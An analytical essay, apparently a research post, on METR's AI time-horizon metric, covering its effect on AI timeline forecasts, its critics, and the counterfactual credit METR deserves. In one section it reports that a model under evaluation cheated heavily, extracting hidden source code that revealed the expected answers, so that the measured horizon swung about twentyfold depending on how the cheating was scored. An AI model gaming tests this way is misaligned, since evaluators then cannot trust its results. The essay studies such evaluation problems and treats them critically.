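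Forecasters would have had good reason to use task length even without METR's data, because uplift is hard to measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought the time horizon's main advantage over uplift was that it is easier to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4x in April 2026. The forecasters' lowest figures, 1.04x to 1.2x, came from an earlier METR study, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If I keep Kokotajlo's other two numbers, starting from 4x gives a forecast of autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04x gives spring 2030.

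Revenue is easier to observe, and forecasters can use it without METR's data. The leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and nobody knows how much revenue a company would have when it automated coding.

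The index had already become the default scale on the AI Futures Project's website. It has the same problem as revenue, since a forecaster has to guess what score an Automated Coder would get. Many people also convert its scores back into METR's unit to make sense of them. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a common rule of thumb equates five points with one doubling of the 80% horizon, so at 15 points a year the horizon doubles every four months. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This was beyond the range METR considered reliable, so the index was extending METR's series as well as competing with it.

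Forecasters could also have compared events with a scenario they had written earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. Kokotajlo used the comparison as a further check on his forecast dates. Such a comparison can use any measure that changes over time, but it requires a scenario written in advance.

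### The report that moved the dates most

The largest change came in November 2026, and METR caused it without using the time horizon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the change.

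The main measurement in that report came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, gives the growth rate since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which fits the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI. Even Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in their model, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

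Lifland and colleagues then made several simple extrapolations that did not use METR's time horizon. They relied instead on employees' estimates of uplift, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing, the index, and AI's skill at choosing research directions. Most of the extrapolations gave dates in 2027, and the latest was mid-2028. By late 2026, forecasters evidently had enough other data to do without the time horizon, though much of that data had not existed in April 2025.

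In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the developers' own reports should have had the same effect without METR. He asked whether people had really needed METR's staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting, and told them, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he noted that six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. He made only minor changes to his own views.

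He has a point about the information, but the forecasters' behaviour suggests that the source mattered to them. They had Anthropic's estimate but changed their dates after METR's came out. They also relied unusually heavily on METR's judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even Cotra, who works at METR, said that the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence, Mother Jones reports.

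The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, METR's report may have moved the dates too far.

### Did the series add information or only confidence?

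Some critics think METR's series made forecasters and their readers more confident without teaching them much about when transformative AI would arrive. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes this case. It argues that the best AI forecasts have been more successful at becoming widely discussed than at reducing ignorance, and complains of "widely shared yet largely unwarranted confidence." AI 2027 had reached millions of people, including the Vice President of the United States.

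The author doubts that working time is a good measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The author also argues that even if AI must master simple skills before transformative ones, knowing when it masters the simple ones may not help predict when it will master the others, just as records of Stone Age canoeing would not have helped anyone predict the moon landing.

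One commenter replied that a trend can be useful without a theory that explains it. Researchers can't explain from first principles why a language model's prediction error falls so regularly with more computation, but they still rely on the pattern. The author agreed that such patterns exist, but thought the evidence for them was stronger than for METR's trend and doubted that they revealed much about dates either.

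The same commenter pointed out that METR had found a similar trend on its messier tasks, although models did worse on them. Another reader answered that even these tasks weren't very messy. He thought METR's work was weak evidence that doubling times would be under a year in many fields, and almost no evidence of how capable AI currently was at the skills he worried about, such as inventing new science.

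As a third commenter argued, AI 2027 depends less on the trend than the essay suggests, because its model extends the horizon only as far as coding for AI research. This is a fair defence of the choice of tasks, but not of the required horizon, which the forecasters had to guess. Naam calculates that the original scenario's horizons are more than 100 times as long as the tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google. A hundredfold error is 6.6 doublings, or more than two years if each doubling takes four months.

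The published forecasts, however, were not very confident. When Lifland forecast the arrival of superhuman coders by extending the time-horizon trend, his 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039. After he revised the forecast in May 2025, it ran from April 2026 to 2052. The interval for his overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the model, extended beyond 2050. His overall median was 2030, so anyone who came away from AI 2027 certain that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027 got that certainty from the title and the chart.

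I think forecasters would have predicted similar dates without METR's series, at least by the summer of 2026. I am less sure about 2025. Forecasters who relied on SWE-bench Verified, with its 70-day doubling time, would probably have predicted earlier dates, while others might have gone back to computation and surveys and disagreed even more. Their confidence would have changed a little. Kokotajlo said he was somewhat more confident because his three methods agreed, and without METR he would have had only two.

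The biggest difference would have been in presentation. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start," and no other measure at the time produced a straight line in units most readers already understood. Without that line, the group could still have published a scenario set in 2027, but readers would have found it harder to see where the date came from or to check a few months later whether AI was on course.

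## Would another group's version have had the same effect?

Another group's version of METR's measure could have had a different effect even if it had appeared in the same month. If OpenAI had published the chart in March 2025 with its own models at the top, many readers would have taken it for advertising, and Anthropic and Google would have had little reason to cite it. So how much difference METR made depends on how good and credible the substitute would have been, as well as how late it would have come.

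The credit METR deserves for bringing the time horizon into use early also depends on whether the measure helped the people who used it. If it misled them, METR deserves little credit and may even have done harm.

### How would the producers have differed?

Any outsider can test rival companies' models once they are on sale, and other researchers have since done so with METR's method. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to mathematical programming problems, and the resulting 50% and 80% horizons made the models easy to rank. *Think Fast* (2026) used questions from many benchmarks to estimate horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. It found a doubling time of about a year, nearly twice METR's 207 days. If that trend had been the famous one, readers would have found AI progress much less alarming, though both trends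 are exponential.

Comparisons over several years are harder for an academic group, which usually publishes a paper and moves on. They also get more expensive as models improve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 for one person's attempt at a 160-hour task, and that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. METR's own series isn't perfectly comparable over time either, because METR has changed its tasks. According to METR, the change did reduce uncertainty, lowering the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

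METR has published results that made its own chart look worse. On 3 March 2026 it corrected an error in the program that fits the curves. The program should have found the values of h and β that best matched each model's successes and failures, but it also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Alexander Barry explained in a research note for METR (2026) that this tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, and so exaggerated growth.

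The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's corrected horizon was 12 hours. METR's Joel Becker had quoted 14.5 hours in an interview with Lee, apparently using the figure from before the correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six to seven weeks of progress at METR's doubling time of 143 days, so the correction made little difference to the trend.

Barry also gave reasons why the corrected figure might still be too high. Without the tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the human times might also be inflating the best models' horizons. He roughly estimated that fixing these errors would cut those horizons by 30%, but he couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. In a Twitter post that Lee quotes, METR's David Rein insisted that people should take METR's warnings about noise in the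 figure literally.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
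| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or nearly two years of progress at 143 days per doubling. METR (2026) published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A company with a model to sell would have been tempted to report only one. OpenAI would not have wanted the resulting Transformer story, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

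Still, METR was less free to publish than this suggests. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5.6 Sol post, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR also relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI in judging that the model was not far ahead of others.

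Labs sometimes publish awkward results themselves. OpenAI explained publicly why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, its own benchmark, and its report on research agents included the agents' low success rates on longer tasks. So covering models from competing companies sets METR apart from a lab more clearly than candour does.

METR's largest advantage over a lab was public trust. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen quote a New York Times description of METR as "the world's informal A.I. umpire". Readers now have to rely on that trust for METR's report on Anthropic, whose redactions keep them from checking its claims, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out. One reason to believe the report is that, according to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

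A government institute might have matched METR on several of these points. It could have tested every company's models, perhaps before release, and paid for long tasks while ministers supported the work. But it might have kept results about hacking or weapons secret, and people who distrust the government would probably have distrusted its chart.

| | METR | AI company | Academic group | Government institute |
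| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals' models | Yes, but not every release | Mostly its own | Yes, once public | Yes, perhaps before release |
| Comparable over years | Mostly, despite new tasks | Possible, but staff change what they delegate | Unlikely without long-term funding | Likely while political support lasts |
| Awkward results | Yes, subject to review of private information | Sometimes | Probably | Probably, unless secret |
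| Public trust | High, with some strong critics | Low for comparisons with rivals | Probably high, with less attention | Depends on trust in the government |

The entries for METR and the companies rest on what they have done. Most of the others are educated guesses.

### Are the tasks and human timings good enough?

Witkin thinks readers can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores all of them, and none involves working with other people or agents. Few carry a penalty for a single mistake or require careful use of a scarce resource. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

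METR itself had listed these differences. It had also rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this result should have been the headline, and that the chart would then have had far less impact.

He is right that the headline horizons are a poor guide to messy work. But METR found a similar trend on the messier tasks, so his objection affects the estimated length of the horizons much more than how fast they grow.

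METR can't easily fix the problem, either. In a METR post about the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa explains that companies can train models on any task a program can grade. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the labs do. Its November 2026 update instead added more tasks that call for judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of AI hype, welcomed the change but said that much more work was needed.

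Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. By his count, about a third of the HCAST tasks in the paper have solutions that companies could have included in training data. Barry later recalculated the 2026 suite's results without the published tasks, and most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the tasks, and Barry thought the model might simply be very good at the optimisation problems in RE-Bench. His check doesn't fully answer Witkin, because a task that METR keeps private can still be based on a problem with a published solution.

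Witkin's most serious complaint is about the people METR timed. They came mainly from the professional networks of METR's employees, and he estimates that each task had about three successful attempts. METR also paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly.

METR tried to offset this with bonuses, which help but don't remove the problem. Suppose someone earns $60 an hour and the average attempt at a task takes four hours. Success adds half the hourly rate times the average time, which is $120, and being the fastest adds another $240. Someone who succeeds in three hours and is the fastest earns $540. Someone with no hope of being the fastest earns $360 for succeeding in four hours but $420 for succeeding in five, so they would earn more by slowing down.

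Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Errors like these affect the trend less, because they shift every horizon by about the same factor. Even if the human times were ten times too long, the forecast date for a one-month horizon would move by just under two years, the time 3.3 doublings take at METR's long-run rate.

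An error that grows with task length is more worrying. Most of METR's longest tasks have estimated rather than measured times, and Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham warned that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. This is a good reason to trust the seven-month doubling time more than the four-month one.

In the comments at Transformer, which published a version of Witkin's essay, a reader argued that the chart must contain some signal and pointed to METR's study of other kinds of work. Witkin replied that one should not change one's mind at all. He said the benchmarks in that study shared METR's faults because many relied on guesses about how long tasks take humans, and the labs were training hard for all of them. He conceded that METR's chart was decent evidence that AI was improving at software engineering.

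That is a strong argument against treating the other benchmarks as independent confirmation, but a less convincing argument for zero. METR's horizons grew about 3,300-fold in the original series, and a small, slow or unrepresentative group of programmers seems unlikely to have produced growth on that scale.

### How far does 50% success carry over to real work?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are unreliable, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to the reaction to METR's May 2026 chart. The chart gave Claude Mythos a time horizon of 16 hours or more, but Marcus pointed out that a model can reach that horizon while failing half the time. Some people said Mythos had "broken" the chart because METR had run out of hard tasks. Marcus answered that the chart would have plenty of room left if METR required 80% or 95% success.

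He also stressed that the chart covers only software and that its trend may not continue, just as a baby who doubles in weight in a few months won't keep doubling until college.

METR agrees with much of this. Kwa writes that people shouldn't give a model every task shorter than its 50% horizon, and that some jobs need success rates of 98% or more. But METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its present tasks. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If designers' mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

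The 80% horizon is an unreliable compromise. METR's curve has only two adjustable values, so a model's results on very hard tasks affect its estimated success on easy ones, and vice versa. Barry, for example, changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now drop more steeply, even though the change could only make it a better model.

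*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's fixed success rate makes progress look too slow, and that models should be compared with humans at each task length instead. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so a model could match them on very long tasks while succeeding less than half the time. By this method, AI would reach human level on METR's tasks in early 2026, or late 2026 with better human baselines. But OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks suggest that such a projection would be a poor guide to real research work.

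Naam bases his case on that kind of work. He found that extrapolated 80% horizons differed from the labs' own data by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, but he doesn't blame METR. He thinks benchmark designers naturally choose clear-cut tasks because they need to score them automatically, and that everyone was building models before real-world data existed.

Part of the gap reflects the slower pace of METR's contractors. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone as fast as those engineers, messiness, vague instructions and everything else explain the remaining factor of about two to seven at OpenAI. The factor of 33 also comes from converting Epoch's index into hours for models that METR had not measured, so some of the error may come from the conversion.

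METR had warned about differences this large. In its study of other kinds of work, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Kwa also says he can't explain why a job's price had no correlation with whether the model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test with paid freelance jobs, since price should be a decent proxy for hours of work.

Marcus and Naam make a good case against using the horizon to estimate how much work someone can hand to an AI, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. Whether the chart did harm depends on how many people used it in the way Marcus and Naam criticise, and many reportedly did. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review said people often misinterpreted the original plot.

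### What statisticians found in METR's data

METR publishes the results of individual runs, so critics have been able to test its conclusions. In February 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four statistical models to the second edition. The models fitted past results equally well but produced very different forecasts. Moss still thought METR's analysis was right on the main points.

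The October re-analysis by Fithian and Nguyen covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They did not challenge the exponential growth, because METR's formula doesn't use the models' release dates and so can't have created the trend. They also found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well across the whole suite.

But they didn't accept that equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress. Task difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their revised curves predicted unseen results better than METR's did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Estimates for the strongest models barely changed.

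Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they matched the pair's own improved horizons. METR's number may therefore work better as a general ability score, like Epoch's index, than as a literal number of hours. Fithian and Nguyen warn that nobody knows whether the link between time and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than the present ones. They also assumed that METR's tasks were realistic and its human times meaningful, so their results can't settle Witkin's objections.

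In February 2026 Ord gave up his half-life idea and concluded from METR's chart that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) shows why METR's curve can't establish that.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. On average, 30% of attempts fail in the first hour. Most surviving attempts are at easy tasks, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour, and 19% of those left fail in the third. Anyone who looked only at the averages would think the agent was becoming less likely to fail as it worked.

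Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the two successes are more likely, the risk per hour is higher on the longer task.

Under Zhao's assumptions, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. The data suggested a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's first edition, possibly because early mistakes cause later ones. In the second edition, nine of the ten strongest models showed the same result in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, or only tasks with estimated times. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked, and that METR's data can't verify several of the assumptions.

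None of these studies overturned the exponential trend on METR's tasks. The exact horizons, the 80% figures and the forecasts for longer tasks held up much less well. METR had expressed doubts about all three, but the chart circulated more widely than those doubts.

### Did the chart speed up the race?

Some people who find METR's measurements useful still worry about making them famous. One reader on a discussion forum called the time horizon nearly the last benchmark labs should be optimising. High scores require models that can work independently for long periods on tasks relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A well-known chart might encourage companies to compete on these abilities. Another critic suspected, from anecdotes, that the chart had influenced large investments, but admitted he hadn't been in any boardrooms.

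A METR researcher who had worked on the paper replied, speaking only personally, that companies already believed in recursive self-improvement and were aiming for it, while the public didn't know it might be possible within a few years. The researcher wanted to tell the public what the labs believed, and thought the project's overall effect was still highly positive.

The researcher also described what would have happened if the main effect had been more investment in self-improvement: companies would have asked METR how to make their models act more independently, customers would have chosen models by time horizon, and leaked company plans would have included time-horizon targets. METR had also tried to avoid encouraging a contest, for example by not publishing a leaderboard or colouring the chart by company. The reader who had raised the worry thought this seemed reasonable. Someone who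 appeared to work at a frontier lab added that the labs had their own reasons, unrelated to METR's benchmark, to care about long tasks and AI research.

The charge holds only if the chart changed what companies built or how much money they raised. The evidence that it did is thin and mostly anecdotal, such as The Indian Express's remark about competition over scores. OpenAI was already building benchmarks for coding and machine-learning agents in 2024. A lab employee's denial is weak evidence alone, but it fits with that history. An effect on investors is harder to rule out, because they had seen a trend line that seemed to lead to month-long tasks, and nobody has published a study of how they responded.

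METR's defence depends on companies having had this aim before the chart came out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's "progress toward recursive self-improvement", and a 2026 statement reprinted by Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. These documents are good evidence of what companies wanted in 2026, but they appeared more than a year after the chart, so they can't prove that companies already had this aim in March 2025.

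The defence also depends on the public having learned something true and useful. Fithian and Nguyen provide some support for this, writing that the chart helped to inspire calls for slower AI development, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. But Naam's findings weaken this part of the defence too. If people supported a slowdown because the chart led them to think AI could already do days of real research unsupervised, they supported it for the wrong reason.

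If another group would soon have drawn the same chart, METR is less responsible for any benefit or harm the chart caused. Any harm also has to be weighed against the effect of what people would have used in the meantime, such as the trend in SWE-bench Verified scores or agents' run times, which might have misled them more.

### Which features were METR's own?

METR's most distinctive contribution was to keep doing the tedious work. It paid people to attempt long tasks, ran new models on the same suite, looked for cheating, and kept correcting figures that were already famous. Another group could have done this, but it would have needed a steady budget and staff willing to spend years on one measure. Journalists and labs also already knew METR's work, so a new evaluator with identical data would probably have had to wait for the same attention.

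Almost any outside group's version would have had the other features. Epoch AI or a university would also have compared rival companies' models without selling one of its own. Either could have explained the uncertainty as well as METR did and released its data for others to check.

The chart's weaknesses had less to do with who published it. Anyone who wanted cheap, repeatable scores would have chosen tasks that a program could check, and would have run short of long tasks as models improved. The task length at a 50% success rate is the easiest to estimate from a small set of tasks, so another group would probably have chosen that rate too. People would have been just as likely to read the hours on that group's chart as hours of real work.

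An academic or government version could have served forecasters nearly as well if someone had kept funding it. A lab's version would have been a much poorer substitute, because the public would have had no comparison between companies and much less reason to believe the result.

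## How long would the delay have been, and how much credit follows?

Several groups had the means to build a substitute for METR's measure, but none had done so by March 2025. One of them might soon have built one, since people often invent or discover the same thing independently. Social scientists call such cases multiple discoveries and have been counting them for a century.

### How often do people discover the same thing twice?

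The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiple discoveries in 1922. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to railways. Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas asking whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton drew on a list of 264 cases.

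The preconditions for the time horizon existed by early 2025. The idea was public, agents could do useful work, and some coding and hacking tasks already came with data on how long they took humans. If Ogburn and Thomas were right, someone else would soon have put these together.

But a list of multiple discoveries is a biased sample, because it includes only discoveries that at least two people made. Merton believed that multiple discoveries were very common, but he pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that we usually know only about the scientists who solved a problem, not how many others tried and failed. So we don't know how many people have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely.

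Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, retells a thought experiment by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price that shows how much a list can leave out. A thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 368 apples are touched by no one, 368 by one man, and 264 by two or more. (Bikard says that 63% of the touched apples are touched by several men, but the model's formula gives 42%.) Someone who listed only the 264 would think that several men had reached for every apple.

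The lists also depend on what counts as the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas had grouped different inventions under general names such as "the electric telegraph". A list with an entry for "measures of AI agents' progress" would have the same fault, because it would group METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's index and the hacking benchmark Cybench as one discovery made three times, though only METR's measure gives a task length at a stated success rate.

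Another bias makes independent discovery look rarer than it could have been. People capable of making a discovery often stop when they hear that someone else has made it, and nobody can tell from the record whether they would have finished.

Bikard built his own list with a computer program instead of relying on historians. He started with 42,106 articles from 15 leading journals and looked for pairs of papers that the articles cited together. The papers in a pair had to have no author in common and appear no more than one calendar year apart. More than half of the articles that cited either paper had to cite both, consistently side by side, for example in the same parentheses. Bikard took this as a sign that other scientists were dividing the credit for one discovery. From about 17 million pairs, he identified 578 discoveries by 1,246 teams. A later version of the list has 10,927 pairs,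 according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

Bikard's method finds near-ties much more consistently, but it can't show how long a typical substitute would take. Its rules exclude any rival who was two years behind. The data also leave out rivals who gave up and those whose papers got little of the credit.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins, and could see some of the work that Bikard's method misses. Before publishing a structure, the biologists have to upload it to a shared archive, which keeps it secret until its release, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same or a very similar structure before either becomes public, the teams almost certainly worked independently. The archive also includes structures whose discoverers never publish a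 paper.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of 67,297 projects. The chance of losing a race between submission and publication was about 3%, but the 822 biologists they surveyed guessed 27% on average. The biologists knew their field well and still overestimated the risk ninefold. People who feel sure that somebody else would have drawn METR's chart within months could be making a similar mistake.

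New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* converts figures like these into a delay. It assumes a 2–3% chance each year that someone else publishes a given idea. If that chance stays constant, the probability that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. However, Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the few months between submission and publication. If the chance were 3% every four months, it would be almost 9% a year, and the probability of 20 years without publication would fall to 16%.

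Important ideas also attract more people. Papers about the proteins in Hill and Stein's races received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other proteins. New Things Under the Sun suggests that the chance of someone publishing an important idea in a given year might be 10%, which leaves a 12% probability that nobody publishes it in 20 years. It also suggests that the ideas most easily lost are those that turn out to be important but didn't look important beforehand.

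The Cold War offers some evidence of what happens when one research community has to manage without another's work. New Things Under the Sun recounts that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and could find no one in America to help. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems.

A yearly chance of 10% would mean an average wait of about ten years for a substitute. That is probably a large overestimate for the time horizon because, unlike most scientific ideas, it had several well-funded organisations working close to it and concerned a product whose abilities were doubling every few months. Still, the labs hadn't treated task length as important enough to measure, and the low rates in other fields are a reason to take delays of several years seriously.

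### A simple model of the delay

The numbers in this model are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose METR publishes nothing and three kinds of rival could produce a comparable measure: AI companies at a rate of 0.5 a year, outside research groups such as Epoch AI at 0.3, and universities at 0.2. A rate differs slightly from a yearly probability. At a constant rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of success within a year is 39%.

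If the rivals work independently, their rates add up to a total rate, R, of 1 a year. The probability that nobody has produced the measure after t years is

P = e^(−Rt)

The average delay is 1/R, or 12 months. The median is ln 2/R, or about 8 months, because a few very long delays raise the average. There is a 14% chance that nobody produces the measure within two years.

Twelve months is 1.7 doublings of METR's time horizon at one doubling every seven months, and 3 at one every four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so a chart that first appeared a year later would have started with models at roughly three hours at the slower rate, or eight at the faster. A rival making that chart would have needed very long tasks from the start.

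The average delay depends heavily on how sure we are of the rate. Suppose R is equally likely to be 3 or one third a year. The average delay is four months at the higher rate and three years at the lower one, so the overall average is 20 months. Averaging the two rates first would give 1.67 a year and an average delay of only about seven months. The median delay, allowing for both possible rates, is also about seven months. So one can reasonably think a substitute would probably have come within a year and still expect an average delay of well over a year.

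Adding the rates also assumes that any one rival can do the whole job. Merton thought that others would eventually have made a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a number of them to replace everything the genius did. METR's work looks similar on a small scale. OpenAI had time estimates, the Cybench team had competition times, and Epoch AI had scores for many companies' models. If a substitute needs one group to collect human timings and another to set up a continuing series, and each takes a year on average, the expected delay is 18 months when they work at the same time and two years when the second has to wait for the first.

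We can test the rate a little against one period. OpenAI's time estimates and Cybench's solve times were public from August 2024, but nobody had turned them into a time-horizon chart when METR published seven months later. The probability of seven months without such a chart is e^(−7/12), or 0.56, if R was 1, and 0.17 if R was 3.

The silence is therefore about three times as likely at the lower rate. If the two rates were equally likely to begin with, the lower one now has a probability of about 76%. This is weak evidence against a short delay, and there are two reasons to discount it further. Some potential rivals knew what METR was doing and may have left the job to it. Agents were also less capable in 2024, so the rate may have been lower then than it would have been in 2025.

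We can't extend the test beyond March 2025, because after that a rival who published nothing might have had no interest in the measure or might have been using METR's.

### Different delays for different pieces

One rate can't describe all of METR's work. The following ranges are judgements based on what rivals had done and what they still lacked.

| | No-paper case | No-organisation case | No-community case |
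| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The idea of judging agents by task length | No delay | No delay | Up to a year |
| Human timings for long software tasks | No delay | 6 months to 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| A maintained public series covering several developers | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 3 years | 2 years or more, possibly never |

The idea was public by mid-2023, so only the no-community case could have delayed it, and probably not by much.

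The human timings depend much more on METR's existence. In the no-organisation case, the lower end of the range comes from GDPval, because OpenAI collected those completion times for its own reasons and published the results six months after METR's announcement. The upper end allows for GDPval having covered professional work in general rather than long software tasks.

METR's maintained series of task-length measurements is the hardest part of its work to replace. If METR had not existed, the nearest substitutes would have been Epoch AI's index, which did not measure in units of human work, and OpenAI's 2026 chart, which did not include other companies' models. Either group could have added what was missing, so an estimated delay of one to three years seems reasonable, with some chance of a much longer one.

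These ranges use the stricter standard for a comparable measure. Under the looser standard, the delay would have ended in late 2025 with Epoch AI's index.

### What METR added, and what it shares

The credit METR deserves depends on more than the length of the delay. Suppose a public time horizon provides one unit of benefit a year for three years, after which nobody needs it. METR publishes one at the start, and without METR, a rival would have published an equally good one a year later.

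But-for credit, also called counterfactual credit, covers only the benefit that would have been lost without a given party. The total benefit is 3 units with METR and would have been 2 without it, from the rival's version, so METR's but-for credit is 1. The rival's is zero, since removing the rival changes nothing. Nobody gets credit for the other 2 units, although people benefited from them and METR did the work.

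The delay model gives an expected value when the rival's date is uncertain. Over the same three years, METR's but-for credit averages 0.95 units if the total rate is 1 a year, 0.33 if it is 3, and 1.9 if it is one third. So METR's share of the benefit could be anywhere from about 11% to 63%, and we can barely measure the rate that determines it.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always divides the whole benefit. To calculate it, imagine that the parties join a group one at a time, record how much each adds on joining, and average over every possible order. The order has nothing to do with who publishes first. In this example there are only two orders:

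| Order of joining | METR adds | The rival adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, then the rival | 3 | 0 |
| The rival, then METR | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

When the rival joins first, it produces only two units because it would start a year late. METR then adds the missing first year. On average, METR gets two units and the rival gets one.

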